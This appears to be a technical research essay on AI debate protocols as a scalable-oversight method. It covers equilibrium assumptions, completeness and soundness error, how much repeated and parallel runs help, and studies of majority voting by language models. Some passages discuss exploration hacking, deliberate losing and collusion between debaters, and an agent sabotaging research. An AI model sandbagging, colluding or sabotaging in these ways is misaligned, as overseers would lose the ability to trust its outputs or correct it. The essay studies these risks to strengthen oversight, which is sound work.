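The post also gives a case where Bob can't do this. If the task is to find an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into one fixed output, inventing a solved example is as hard as solving the problem. If the output can vary between problems, inventing one is easy, because Bob can choose an input and compute its output. Another commenter pointed out that the fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that this would count against her only if the invented problem were as hard as the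 real one, and that nobody knew how to state that assumption in a useful form.

### Letting Bob be uncertain

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can answer the factoring lie with probabilities. Suppose ten intervals remain, exactly one contains a factor, and a person can check any single interval. Alice says that x is prime. Bob has run the test, so he gives her answer probability 0, and she receives no initial reward. He then says that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor, and that each is equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with the probability of 0 he gave her answer, and it gives each interval a 0.9 probability of containing no factor.

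Alice picks an interval and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, but one time in ten the interval contains the factor and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. Saying "too high" would also earn her zero on average. So the lie that won almost every recursive debate now earns nothing on average, even though Bob still has no idea where the factor is.

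To do better, Alice would need to know something about the factor's location that Bob's probabilities leave out. If she secretly knew the factors, she could always pick a safe interval and gain 0.1. Bob uses his extra computation to consult her strategy, so that he can use whatever her play reveals. The requirement on Bob is therefore weaker than in recursive debate but still substantial, because his probabilities must be good enough that Alice cannot gain by exploiting them.

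### Trusting a model because it is optimal

At the end of the honest debate about primes below 16, the verifier has checked one fact, that 13 is prime. This supports the total of six primes only if we assume that Bob would have found any error. When a coin-tossing Bob misses the error in Alice's claim of seven primes, the verifier also checks one number and finds her count for that number correct.

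Evan Hubinger made this distinction part of a definition in his 2020 forum post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which ranks training proposals by the hardest class of problems they can reach. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for each problem in it, a polynomial-time human has a strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer. A person who knew that a model was optimal could therefore trust its output, which Hubinger notes is different from being able to verify it.

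He also says that debate reaches a smaller complexity class if we don't assume optimal play and count only what the human can verify. A commenter couldn't find this remark in the 2018 paper, and took the remark to mean that plain checking gives NP. The person who replied agreed. On that reading, the step from NP to PSPACE depends on knowing that the debaters play optimally. One participant said the benefit of the method is that we need to trust only that the model has reached the optimal equilibrium, instead of trusting the model itself.

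Another participant argued that this trust would be misplaced. Assuming that PSPACE is larger than P, debate at equilibrium would solve problems outside P, which physical machines can't do in practice. Physical machines therefore can't play the equilibrium strategy, and safety arguments that describe only the equilibrium don't show that any real system is safe.

Two replies accepted much of this. One compared the theorems to proofs that a learning algorithm would reach the best policy given unlimited data and computation. It argued that such a proof is still a reason to prefer the algorithm, even though nobody has unlimited data. The other agreed that arguments about equilibrium may not carry over to real models, and concluded that people should look for guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

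The objection is strong against Theorem 1, because nobody could build its optimal players for large, hard problems. It is weaker against the later theorems, which were written with efficient honest strategies in mind. The companion result to the main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also allows slightly imperfect play. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as possible. If play is close enough to such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly.

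"Close enough" is a demanding condition. With ρ = 1.5, ten rounds of subclaims, and ε = 0.01, the theorem gives an accuracy above 95%, but both players must be within about 0.00012 of their best achievable payoffs. For comparison, Alice's guaranteed payoff is about 0.012. Provability and stability may each fail on at most about one question in 8,650 (by arithmetic). The theorem gives no accuracy figure for players who miss the payoff margin.

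### From a winning strategy to a trained debater

All these theorems show that a good strategy exists. Training still has to find it. Buhl and colleagues keep the two apart in their safety case sketch, where the first key claim is that training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium. They divide it into three parts:

- An efficient pair of models at such an equilibrium exists. A mathematical proof can establish this.
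- Training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater. A developer can look for diminishing returns from further training.
- That local equilibrium is also approximately global, so that no large change of strategy would help much either.

The debate theorems address the first part. The third is the hardest to support. As weak evidence for it, Buhl and colleagues cite the fact that equilibria are quick to compute in Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table of strategies and payoffs. Debate between language models is not such a game, and they say it is still considerably uncertain whether gradient descent can reach the equilibrium in a realistic time.

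The coin-tossing Bob shows one way training can stall. In 10,000 practice debates about the primes below 2²⁰, he has about a 1% chance of catching Alice's single error even once. If he learned to make the last choice perfectly, his success rate would double to about one in 500,000, and training would still hardly ever reward him for it. Self-play may reduce the problem, since an untrained Alice makes many errors and Bob can learn from the easy ones first. Irving and colleagues list this natural progression as an advantage of debate.

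Prover-estimator debate is also designed to improve the signal. In a recursive debate with three subclaims per round and ten rounds, a Bob who picks at random needs about 59,000 debates (3^10) on average to catch one flaw. In prover-estimator debate, this figure grows with ρ instead of the number of subclaims, so for ρ = 1.5 it is about 58 (1.5^10), ignoring constants.

A debater could also deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never try a certain kind of counterargument because he doesn't want people to learn of it. From outside, training would appear to have converged. Buhl and colleagues consider this the main way to end up at the wrong equilibrium, though they call that judgement mostly a hunch.

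The sketch calls for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, and lists ideas for getting them. One is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward better exploration could bring. The sketch describes the lack of a known way to obtain robust guarantees as a major gap.

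The gap also affects how developers should read the payoffs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using Alice's expected payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. With ρ = 1.5 and one round of subclaims, her payoff for being right every time is 0.444. If Bob responds as well as the soundness theorem requires, with an error term of 0.01, an average payoff of 0.42 means that Alice is right at least 92% of the time. But suppose Alice is wrong every time, and Bob shares all her false beliefs and gives each of her answers probability 1. If she says "about right" from then on, her payoff still works out to 0.444 per question. A low payoff is therefore always a warning, but a high one is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that Bob plays well.

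### Does debate presuppose a truthful debater?

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal computational abilities, one of which is truthful. They worry most about the need for a truthful model, which they trace to the central claim of the 2018 paper. That claim may or may not hold in a particular setting.

Some debate theorems allow the debaters to have unequal abilities, though in practice an outmatched debater may well lose. Doubly-efficient debate lets the dishonest debater have unlimited computing power, as long as the honest debater can carry out the prescribed strategy. Prover-estimator debate gives Bob, the estimator, more computation than Alice, the prover.

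The game is supposed to produce truthfulness. Debate is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains by lying, and he gains by exposing her whether or not he cares about the truth. In a section headed "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues stress that their debaters choose what to argue for and may both defend the same answer, so neither is assigned to deceive. They also consider debaters that remember earlier debates. Memory does not change optimal play, because in a zero-sum game two debaters cannot both benefit from trading favours.

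This reply explains why a debater might be honest, but the theorems still assume honesty. The soundness result for doubly-efficient debate, for example, assumes that Bob plays the honest strategy. The incentive can lead him to play it only if exposing the lie is feasible and training teaches him how. In the factoring example under the recursive rules, Bob can't refute Alice even though he has every reason to.

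The argument from incentives also assumes that the debaters aim only to win. A model with another aim could lose deliberately, and two models that both aimed to get a false answer accepted could leave it unchallenged. The zero-sum payoffs would then penalise the loser, but training would determine whether that penalty changed its behaviour. Chen and colleagues avoid the issue by removing the second debater, but their results cover only computations that tolerate some wrong oracle answers, or oracles with a special algebraic structure.

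## Reading the error numbers

The verdict can be wrong even when the honest debater plays exactly as prescribed, and a theorem limits how often. In the doubly-efficient debate paper, the main theorem for uncertain human judgement has "completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5". These fractions bound the probability of a verdict on a single claim, though a reader used to benchmarks might picture a judge who gets 60% of test questions right. The difference is easiest to see by putting one claim through the protocol twice.

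### One claim, debated twice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a literature review on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan includes steps such as leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the paper treats each judgement as a random draw, as if the verifier picked a person at random and asked them.

At each such step, Alice states what share of people would say yes. Suppose she says that 3/4 would call a certain study flawed. The debaters then make a random choice with those odds. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, the protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part of the sum, and the study counts as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. If Alice's number is 0.62 and Bob's is 0.71, the sum is 1.33, so the result is 0.33 and the study counts as flawed. If Bob's number is 0.30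 instead, the result is 0.92 and it does not. The result is random as long as either debater chooses at random, so a dishonest debater cannot control it. Bob can also stop the debate if he thinks Alice has misstated the share, and the verifier then polls people to check.

Two debates on the same question, between the same debaters, can therefore end differently even if nobody makes a mistake. The figures 3/5 and 2/5 are probabilities over these random choices, with the claim held fixed. If the caffeine claim is true and Alice plays honestly, then on average at least 600 out of 1,000 debates on that claim should end in acceptance. If it is false and Bob plays honestly, the average should be at most 400. The same limits apply to every claim the theorem covers, including one an adversary has picked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows this in its notation for the same protocol,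 writing Alice's chance of winning as a function of the input x and averaging over the protocol's randomness.

A judge who scores 60% on a test set of 1,000 questions might be right every time on 600 and wrong every time on the other 400. The theorem's guarantee applies to each question, so this judge would fail to meet it on those 400. However, if every question has at least a 60% chance of a correct verdict, the expected score on any test set is at least 60%.

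### Where 3/5 comes from

Most of the error in this theorem comes from the plan, not the debate. The theorem assumes that the plan, carried out in full, would accept a true claim with probability above 2/3 and a false one with probability below 1/3. The proof subtracts 1/150 from 2/3 for small errors in the shares that Alice states. It then multiplies by 49/50 twice, once because Alice's own samples may be misleading and once because the verifier's poll may be. The result is (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.634, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5.

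The same formula gives a better bound for a more reliable plan. If the full plan would accept a true claim 99% of the time, the formula implies that the debate accepts it at least 94% of the time. So 3/5 is the lower bound for the least reliable plan the theorem allows, not an estimate of how debate would perform.

The assumption also excludes any plan whose whole review would come out "yes" half the time on some question. Such a plan does not meet the definition, so the theorem does not apply to it. People may still split evenly over a single study within the review.

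Other numbers would work in place of 3/5, as long as completeness and soundness error lie on either side of 1/2 and the gap between them is constant, meaning that it does not shrink as the inputs get longer. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can then reduce both kinds of error towards zero. If the gap were 1/n for inputs of length n, it would be 0.1 for a ten-bit input but one in a million for a million-bit input, and the number of repeats would have to grow with the input length.

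"Soundness" can also confuse readers because writers use it for two opposite quantities. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, asked whether its "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of 5. Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and only needed to exceed 1/2. He compared them to the definition of BPP, the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm answers correctly on every input with probability above some constant greater than 1/2.

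In that exchange, soundness is the probability of rejecting a false claim, so higher is better, whereas in the paper it is the probability of accepting one, so lower is better. A soundness of 3/5 in the first sense is equivalent to 2/5 in the second. When the sense is unclear, it helps to work out what soundness a judge who rejects everything would have. It would be 0 if the number is an error rate and 1 if it is a success rate.

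### How many accepted claims are false

A developer who acts on accepted claims will want to know how many of them are false. That depends on how many of the debated claims were false to begin with, so it can't be calculated from completeness and soundness error alone.

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 claims and accepts true ones 95% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. This table gives the expected results, calculated from these rates, for three mixtures of true and false claims.

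| Claims heard | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 true, 200 false | 760 | 80 | 9.5% | 88% |
| 500 true, 500 false | 475 | 200 | 30% | 77.5% |
| 200 true, 800 false | 190 | 320 | 63% | 67% |

The judge is the same in every row. In the first row, the judge is right on 88% of claims, but 80 of the 840 accepted claims are false. The accuracy is high mainly because most of the claims were true, since a judge who accepted everything would have scored 80%.

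A judge who only just met the bounds of 3/5 and 2/5 would score 60% on the first mixture, which is worse than accepting everything. The verdicts would still be somewhat informative, because the share of false claims would fall from 20% among all claims to 14% among accepted ones (80 out of 560).

You can't tell from a debate theorem which row applies. A model that chooses what to claim can also change the mixture. If a model makes five false claims in separate debates, and each has a 40% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵).

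### Errors averaged over questions

Like the 3/5 result, a theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* is numbered 6.2, but its probability is over questions drawn from a distribution μ, written as "x ∼ μ" under the P in the formula. Under this theorem, Alice's answer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε when play is close enough to a Stackelberg equilibrium. The probabilities differ because the papers set up the game differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a separate game for each input, whereas prover-estimator debate is one game that starts by drawing a question at random.

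The 5 is the sum of several error allowances. Let the guaranteed payoff of an always-correct Alice be 1, and suppose the actual Alice is wrong on a share γ of the questions. A suitable Bob can limit her payoff to 1 − γ + ε. The Bob she faces may do up to ε worse, so she earns at most 1 − γ + 2ε. If she always answered correctly, she would earn at least 1 − 2ε, since the conditions for completeness can fail on a few questions. Near equilibrium she is within ε of her best possible payoff, so she must earn at least 1 − 3ε. Combining the two bounds on her actual payoff gives γ ≤ 5ε.

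Every step in this argument concerns averages, so the theorem does not restrict which questions Alice gets wrong. With ε = 0.01, she must be right on more than 95% of questions. Suppose Alice is an AI research assistant answering 10,000 questions drawn from μ, and 300 of them ask whether an experiment has a flaw that hides a safety problem. If she is wrong on all 300 and right on everything else, her accuracy is 97%, which is consistent with the theorem. Asking her again would not help, because her strategy in the paper is a fixed function and she would give the same wrong answers.

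If a kind of question makes up a share w of the distribution, the theorem limits the error rate on that kind to 5ε/w. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 10% for a kind that makes up half of all questions and 50% for one that makes up a tenth. For a kind that makes up a twentieth or less, the formula gives 100% or more, so the theorem guarantees nothing. By the same formula, guaranteeing 95% accuracy on a kind that makes up 1% of questions would require an ε of at most 0.0001.

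The guarantee also depends on the mix of questions staying the same. If users began asking the safety question ten times as often, so that it made up 3,000 of every 10,000 questions, the same Alice would be right only 70% of the time.

Soundness holds only on average because Bob's probabilities need to look right to Alice across the whole distribution, not on any one question. Suppose neither debater can tell 100 questions apart, and the correct answer is yes for 90 of them. Bob can give each one a 0.9 probability of yes. He is badly wrong about the ten whose answer is no, but Alice can't exploit this because she doesn't know which ten they are.

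### A guarantee for each question

The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists the averaging as a limitation, and its authors believe this kind of analysis is necessary. Three months later, Li and colleagues, including four of those authors, presented a different protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds on each question.

In their protocol, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or picks one subclaim for the next round. Suppose the claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, just over a quarter, of landing on a false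 subclaim. This argument applies to each question individually, and it works even if Bob has no idea which subclaims are false.

In general, his chance of following the lie through a round is at least 1/ρ, where ρ is again the limit on sensitivity, so his chance of catching Alice over d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1/1,024, so a liar could win up to 1,023 of every 1,024 debates without contradicting the theorem. Even this small chance is useful, because an honest, correct Alice never loses, so repeating the debate many times can expose a liar. But a guarantee that covers every question can still allow a very high error in any one debate, so a reader has to check both the coverage and the error.

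A guarantee for every question also doesn't automatically carry over to trained models. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best policy on each question, but training usually rewards average performance across questions. If one kind of question comes up once in 10,000 debates, losing all of those debates lowers Bob's overall win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so training would put little pressure on him to improve.

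### When an average is enough

An average error rate can be good enough if no small group of errors does much harm. Buhl and colleagues build this condition into their safety case sketch. They imagine an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre, which the developer resets after each run. Sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions, and the developer has to show that the agent is unlikely to take that many, given its error rate. Because nobody can tell where the reward signal fails, they assume that the remaining errors happen exactly where the judge can't catch them and that each does as much damage as possible.

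A low average error rate doesn't by itself rule out sabotage. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the agent averages ten bad actions per run (a 1% error rate), and sabotage takes 50. If the errors were independent, the chance of 50 or more in one run would be less than one in a billion billion. But the average would also be ten if one run in five contained 50 bad actions and the rest contained none. To rule out that pattern, a developer needs a limit on errors within each run or evidence that the errors don't cluster.

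The sketch has some protection against clustering. The developers keep training the agent during deployment, and they debate the finished research paper many times and use it only if it passes every time. Both measures depend on debate catching the errors in question, and the sketch's worst-case assumption puts that in doubt.

Buhl and colleagues say that their argument does not hold in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can cause great harm. But they suggest that human judges may make fewer mistakes on the most serious matters, so the remaining errors would tend to be minor. They call this plausible but give no evidence for it, and a model that searched for gaps in the judges' knowledge would make it less likely.

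### Errors stated as payoffs

The main theorem for prover-estimator debate, Theorem 6.1, gives no error probability for the verdict, because the debate ends in a reward. If Alice meets the conditions for completeness, her average reward is positive however Bob plays, and is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of subclaims. For ρ = 2 and d = 10, that is a reward of 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048, on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader could mistake this for the honest side winning one debate in 2,048.

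The figure means little without the soundness half, which limits Alice's average payoff to her accuracy times 1/2,048, plus an error term η. An Alice who is right 90% of the time can get at most 0.9/2,048 + η against a suitable Bob, while an Alice who is always right gets at least 1/2,048. The theorem separates the two only if the first amount is smaller than the second, so η must be below 0.1/2,048, or 1/20,480.

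Even with η as small as 0.001, the limit for the 90% Alice would be about 0.00144, roughly three times the 1/2,048 that the always-correct Alice is sure of earning. An Alice who was wrong every time could earn up to 0.001 without violating the theorem, which is also more than 1/2,048.

Multiplying all the rewards by 2,048 would make the numbers look better without improving the result, since η would grow by the same factor. Only the size of η relative to the honest payoff matters. Theorem 6.2 accounts for this by setting η to ε/ρ^(d+1). Guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires ε = 0.02, which makes η 1/102,400. This is five times stricter than 1/20,480 because the 5ε must also cover the theorem's other allowances. A smaller η requires more computation from Bob.

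The required η shrinks quickly as ρ grows. Over the same ten rounds, distinguishing 90% accuracy from 100% requires an η below about 1/865 if ρ is 1.5, but below about 1/42,000,000 if ρ is 4, as in the drug-study example (arithmetic).

Chance also makes it hard to estimate Alice's accuracy from her payoffs. In the factoring example with ten intervals, her gains average zero, but single results have a standard deviation of 0.3. If payoffs in the ten-round debate with ρ = 2 varied that much, it would take about 38 million debates to reduce the standard error of the average to 1/20,480.

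## Working out what repetition buys

A verdict that is right three times in five is not very reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat it as a starting point and remark that the gap between completeness and soundness error can, "as usual", be amplified by repeating the protocol and taking the majority outcome. The usual calculation assumes that the correct side has a better than even chance of winning on the question at hand, and that it keeps that chance in every run.

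### From 0.6 to 99%

Suppose the honest debater wins each run with probability 0.6, and the verifier runs the debate k times and accepts the majority result. Let D be the honest debater's losses minus wins, so the vote can go wrong only if D is zero or more. For any number r greater than 1, r^D is at least 1 whenever D is zero or more, so the probability of a wrong vote is at most the average value of r^D.

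That average is easy to find. Each run multiplies the power by r with probability 0.4 (a loss) and by 1/r with probability 0.6 (a win), which on average is a factor of 0.4r + 0.6/r. The factor is smallest when r is the square root of 1.5, where it equals 0.9798. This is just below exp(−0.02), or 0.9802, so after k independent runs

P(wrong majority) ≤ exp(−0.02k).

For a win probability of 1/2 + δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of exp(−2δ²k) after k runs. With a win probability of 0.6, the bound is exp(−0.02k). It falls below 1% when 0.02k exceeds ln 100, about 4.605, which takes 231 runs.

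The bound never understates the error, but it is loose. Up to 45 runs, it is higher than 0.4, the error of a single run. The exact error, found by adding up the binomial probabilities, falls below 1% at 133 runs.

| Runs | Hoeffding's bound on the error | Exact error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 40% |
| 11 | 80% | 25% |
| 101 | 13% | 2.1% |
| 133 | 7% | 0.98% |
| 231 | 0.99% | 0.1% |

"231 runs" and "133 runs" may therefore describe the same protocol. The win probability affects the count far more than the choice of formula does. For an error of 1%, the exact count is 5 runs if the honest side wins 90% of the time, 13 if it wins 80%, and about 13,500 if it wins 51%.

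### Choosing a rule for combining the verdicts

Requiring every run to accept is better than taking a majority vote when a single run always accepts true claims. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof system with a single prover, an AI model that the verifier can restore to an earlier saved state. One run always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/3. The verifier repeats the run k times and accepts only if every run accepts, so true claims still always pass and the soundness error is at most 1/3ᵏ. With 26 runs, that is below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

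The same rule would not work for the protocol with completeness 3/5. If the honest debater wins 60% of runs, the chance of winning all 26 is 0.6²⁶, so the verifier would accept fewer than two true claims in a million. The soundness error would be very low, but only because the verifier would reject almost every claim, like a judge who rejects everything.

In other protocols, majority voting fails. In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, a liar could win 1,023 debates in 1,024, and so would win nearly any majority vote. An honest, correct Alice never loses, so a single loss can be enough to reject the claim. Under that rule, the liar's chance of having a false claim accepted falls below 1% after 4,714 debates (arithmetic).

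The threshold for acceptance needs to lie between the protocol's acceptance rates for true and false claims. Suppose a protocol accepts true claims 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. A majority vote over 100 runs would accept about 97% of false claims. Requiring at least 75 acceptances instead limits each kind of error to about 1.1%, by Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of 0.15.

When completeness is slightly below perfect, requiring every run to accept can increase wrong rejections, and the increase is easy to bound. *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) has a theorem about this for two competing provers who may exchange quantum messages with the verifier. If one run wrongly rejects with probability at most c and wrongly accepts with probability at most s, then accepting only when all k runs accept gives a probability of at most kc for wrong rejection and sᵏ for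 wrong acceptance. Rejecting only when all k runs reject changes these bounds to cᵏ and ks. For c = 0.001 and 26 runs, unanimous acceptance wrongly rejects at most 2.6% of the time. For c = 0.4, the bound kc is uninformative from three runs onward because it exceeds 1.

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues applies the unanimous rule to finished research papers. If the debates were independent and a sound paper passed each one with probability 0.99, it would pass all 26 with probability 0.77.

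Nobody should choose to rerun a debate until it gives the desired answer, but a careless developer may end up doing so. If the soundness error is 1%, a false claim that gets 100 attempts has a 63% chance of passing at least once. Guan and colleagues account for retries when they set their error target. In the proof systems that blockchains use, a cheating prover can retry privately on its own machine, so designers commonly aim to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ steps of work. The verifier in Guan and colleagues' system observes every attempt, so they consider an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ per attempt enough.

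### When the same questions always go wrong

All these calculations concern one claim and its win probability. Suppose instead that a developer knows only that a judge is right 60% of the time on average. If the judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over enough runs will be right on nearly all of them. If the judge is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the other 40%, more runs will not change any of the verdicts.

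The next table adds two cases between these extremes. Every judge in it is right 60% of the time in a single run (arithmetic).

| How often the judge is right | Majority of 11 runs | Majority of 101 runs | Chance that two runs on one question agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 75% | 98% | 52% |
| 0.7 on 80% of questions, 0.2 on the rest | 74% | 80% | 60% |
| 1 on 60% of questions, 0 on the rest | 60% | 60% | 100% |
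| 0.9 on 40% of questions, 0.4 on the rest | 55% | 41% | 64% |

In the last row, repetition makes the judge worse. The judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on most of the questions, and voting makes a wrong answer to those questions nearly certain.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, generalize this to language models that answer the same question many times. They treat each question as having its own hidden success rate. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. For a yes-or-no verdict, that is the share of questions with a success rate above one half. According to their analysis, the vote settles within a few dozen samples. This is compatible with the 133 runs above, because only questions with success rates close to one half take that many.

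Only the first row satisfies the 3/5 and 2/5 bounds. A theorem that guaranteed 60% accuracy only on average would allow all four rows.

A developer can measure the agreement between runs, shown in the last column, without knowing any correct answers. If two runs on the same question nearly always agree, more runs will change few verdicts. High agreement does not show that the verdicts are accurate, though it is easily misread that way. The judge in the third row gives the same verdict on every run of a question and is wrong on 40% of the questions.

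Repeated runs also add less than they seem to when a developer is estimating a judge's accuracy. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey sampling, where several people from one household tell a researcher less than the same number of strangers. If ρ here stands for the correlation between the results of two runs on the same question (in the debate papers the letter means sensitivity), n runs are worth

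n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. In the second row of the table, ρ works out to 1/6. A test with 100 questions and 100 runs on each would then be worth about 570 independent results instead of 10,000. In the third row, ρ is 1 and the test would be worth 100. Asking new questions is nearly always the better use of the budget.

### One after another or all at once

The derivation of exp(−0.02k) assumed independent runs, but the bound also holds if the runs take place one after another and a dishonest debater studies the earlier ones. The 3/5 guarantee holds against every strategy, including those that use earlier runs. An honest debater who plays the prescribed strategy afresh each time therefore has at least a 0.6 chance of winning each new run, whatever happened before, and each run still contributes a factor of at most 0.9798.

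*Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* points out that sequential repetition takes more turns. The alternative is parallel repetition, in which the parties exchange the first messages of every run together, then the second messages, and so on. The same paper describes the risk that the provers may correlate the runs instead of treating them separately, in which case the error may fall more slowly than expected or not at all.

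A game usually credited to the computer scientist Uriel Feige shows how this can happen. Two provers work as a team but cannot communicate. The verifier sends each of them a random bit. Each must then name one of the two provers and a bit, and they win if their answers are identical and the named prover received that bit. The best they can do is win half the time, for example by both always answering "the first prover received 0".

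Now the verifier plays two copies at once, so each prover receives two bits. If the copies were independent, the team would win both with probability 1/4. But the provers can agree on this plan:

- In copy one, both name the first prover. The first prover reports its own bit from copy one, and the second prover reports its own bit from copy two as a guess.
- In copy two, both name the second prover. The second prover reports its own bit from copy two, and the first prover reports its own bit from copy one as a guess.

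Both guesses are right exactly when the first prover's bit in copy one equals the second prover's bit in copy two. The team therefore wins both copies with probability 1/2, the same as for one copy.

For teams of two provers, parallel repetition does work in the long run. According to *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021), Feige and others showed that if one run has soundness error 1 − ε, the error after n parallel runs is not always (1 − ε)ⁿ. In 1998 Ran Raz proved that the error still falls exponentially in any one-round game with two provers, but the exponent is n multiplied by a power of ε and divided by the length of the provers' answers. Raz later showed that a faster rate one might have hoped for does not hold in general, as Kempe (2009) reports in *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers*. The survey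 *Quantum Proofs* (2016) notes that Raz's theorem covers only two provers and calls the situation for more than two "poorly understood".

The number of runs needed depends on how fast the error shrinks with each run. With ε = 0.01, an error of (1 − ε)ⁿ would fall below 1% at 459 runs. If each run instead multiplied the error by 1 − ε², as in one of the bounds Kempe quotes for a more powerful kind of team, it would take about 46,000 runs by my calculation, which ignores constants.

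Running a protocol in parallel may not reduce its error if the protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor's *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* gives four-round protocols for which it does not. Slides by Haitner (2009) illustrate the attack with safes. Roughly, the verifier locks a random bit in a safe, and the cheating prover must answer with a safe that holds a matching bit. In a single run, the prover can only guess. With two verifiers at once, it can use each one's safe to answer the other, and both accept whenever their bits are equal, which is half the time.

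This problem doesn't affect protocols with at most three rounds, but it can be severe for longer ones. Pietrzak and Wikström (2012), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, constructed a single eight-round protocol whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of parallel runs. Haitner, in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, showed how to change any such protocol slightly so that parallel repetition reduces the error, though the change makes a single run slightly less sound.

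### Which of these warnings apply to debate

In a plain debate, the two debaters are opponents who read every message, unlike the isolated team in Feige's game. If the claim is false and Bob plays his honest strategy separately in each copy, he and the verifier can be treated as a single verifier, as in the construction by Chiesa and colleagues, and Alice is the only prover. Parallel repetition is known to lower the error exponentially against a single prover with unlimited computing power.

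The 2010 theorem on competing provers gives the same result directly for unanimous votes. It should also cover ordinary debates, because a quantum verifier can measure every message to reduce it to ordinary bits. An earlier thesis, *Short Quantum Games*, left open whether a majority vote works in the quantum setting. A majority vote does work in an ordinary debate with public messages, because Alice learns nothing about the random choices in one copy from those in another. Her best plan for winning the vote is therefore to maximise her chance in each copy separately.

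The theorem with completeness 3/5, however, is about debate with cross-examination, where a party can put a question to a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. The copies of a dishonest Alice share a strategy and cannot communicate, so they do form a cooperating team. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not specify whether their repeated runs are sequential or parallel. Feige's game is a good reason to read their remark as referring to sequential runs, for which the simple calculation holds.

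The warning about limited provers applies to the argument systems of Chen and colleagues. It may also apply to prover-estimator debate, because if Alice plays many copies jointly, her strategy may fall outside the set the theorem covers.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

When language models act as judges, whether voting helps depends on how the models' errors are distributed. Several recent experiments measured this distribution for models that answer questions, which is easier to score than judging debates.

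Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied repeated answers from the same model. Eight open-weight models each answered 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge eight times, giving 74,944 answers in total. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can work with or without a written chain of reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the two modes with everything else held fixed.

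The main measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. Switching reasoning on raised it in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. A correct answer with less than half the votes still wins if the wrong answers are scattered, but it can lose if many of them are identical.

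Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's answers were correct, from an average of 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the benchmark MATH-500, going from one answer to a vote of eight eliminated about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning.

The second figure is more relevant for debates with a yes-or-no verdict. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong verdicts can't scatter across several answers and let the right one win with less than half the votes. The share of questions on which the judge is right less than half the time therefore matters most, because repeating the debate on those questions makes a wrong majority more likely.

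Althoubi also cites two other studies from 2026 that tested repeated sampling on GPQA-Diamond. In Bahuguna's, majority voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another, as in the last row of the table of judges. In Ding's, gpt-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed. Althoubi treats that figure with caution because it came from students' coursework that did not record the exact model versions.

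Giving more weight to confident answers did not help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on every model and benchmark, 280 combinations in all, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests.

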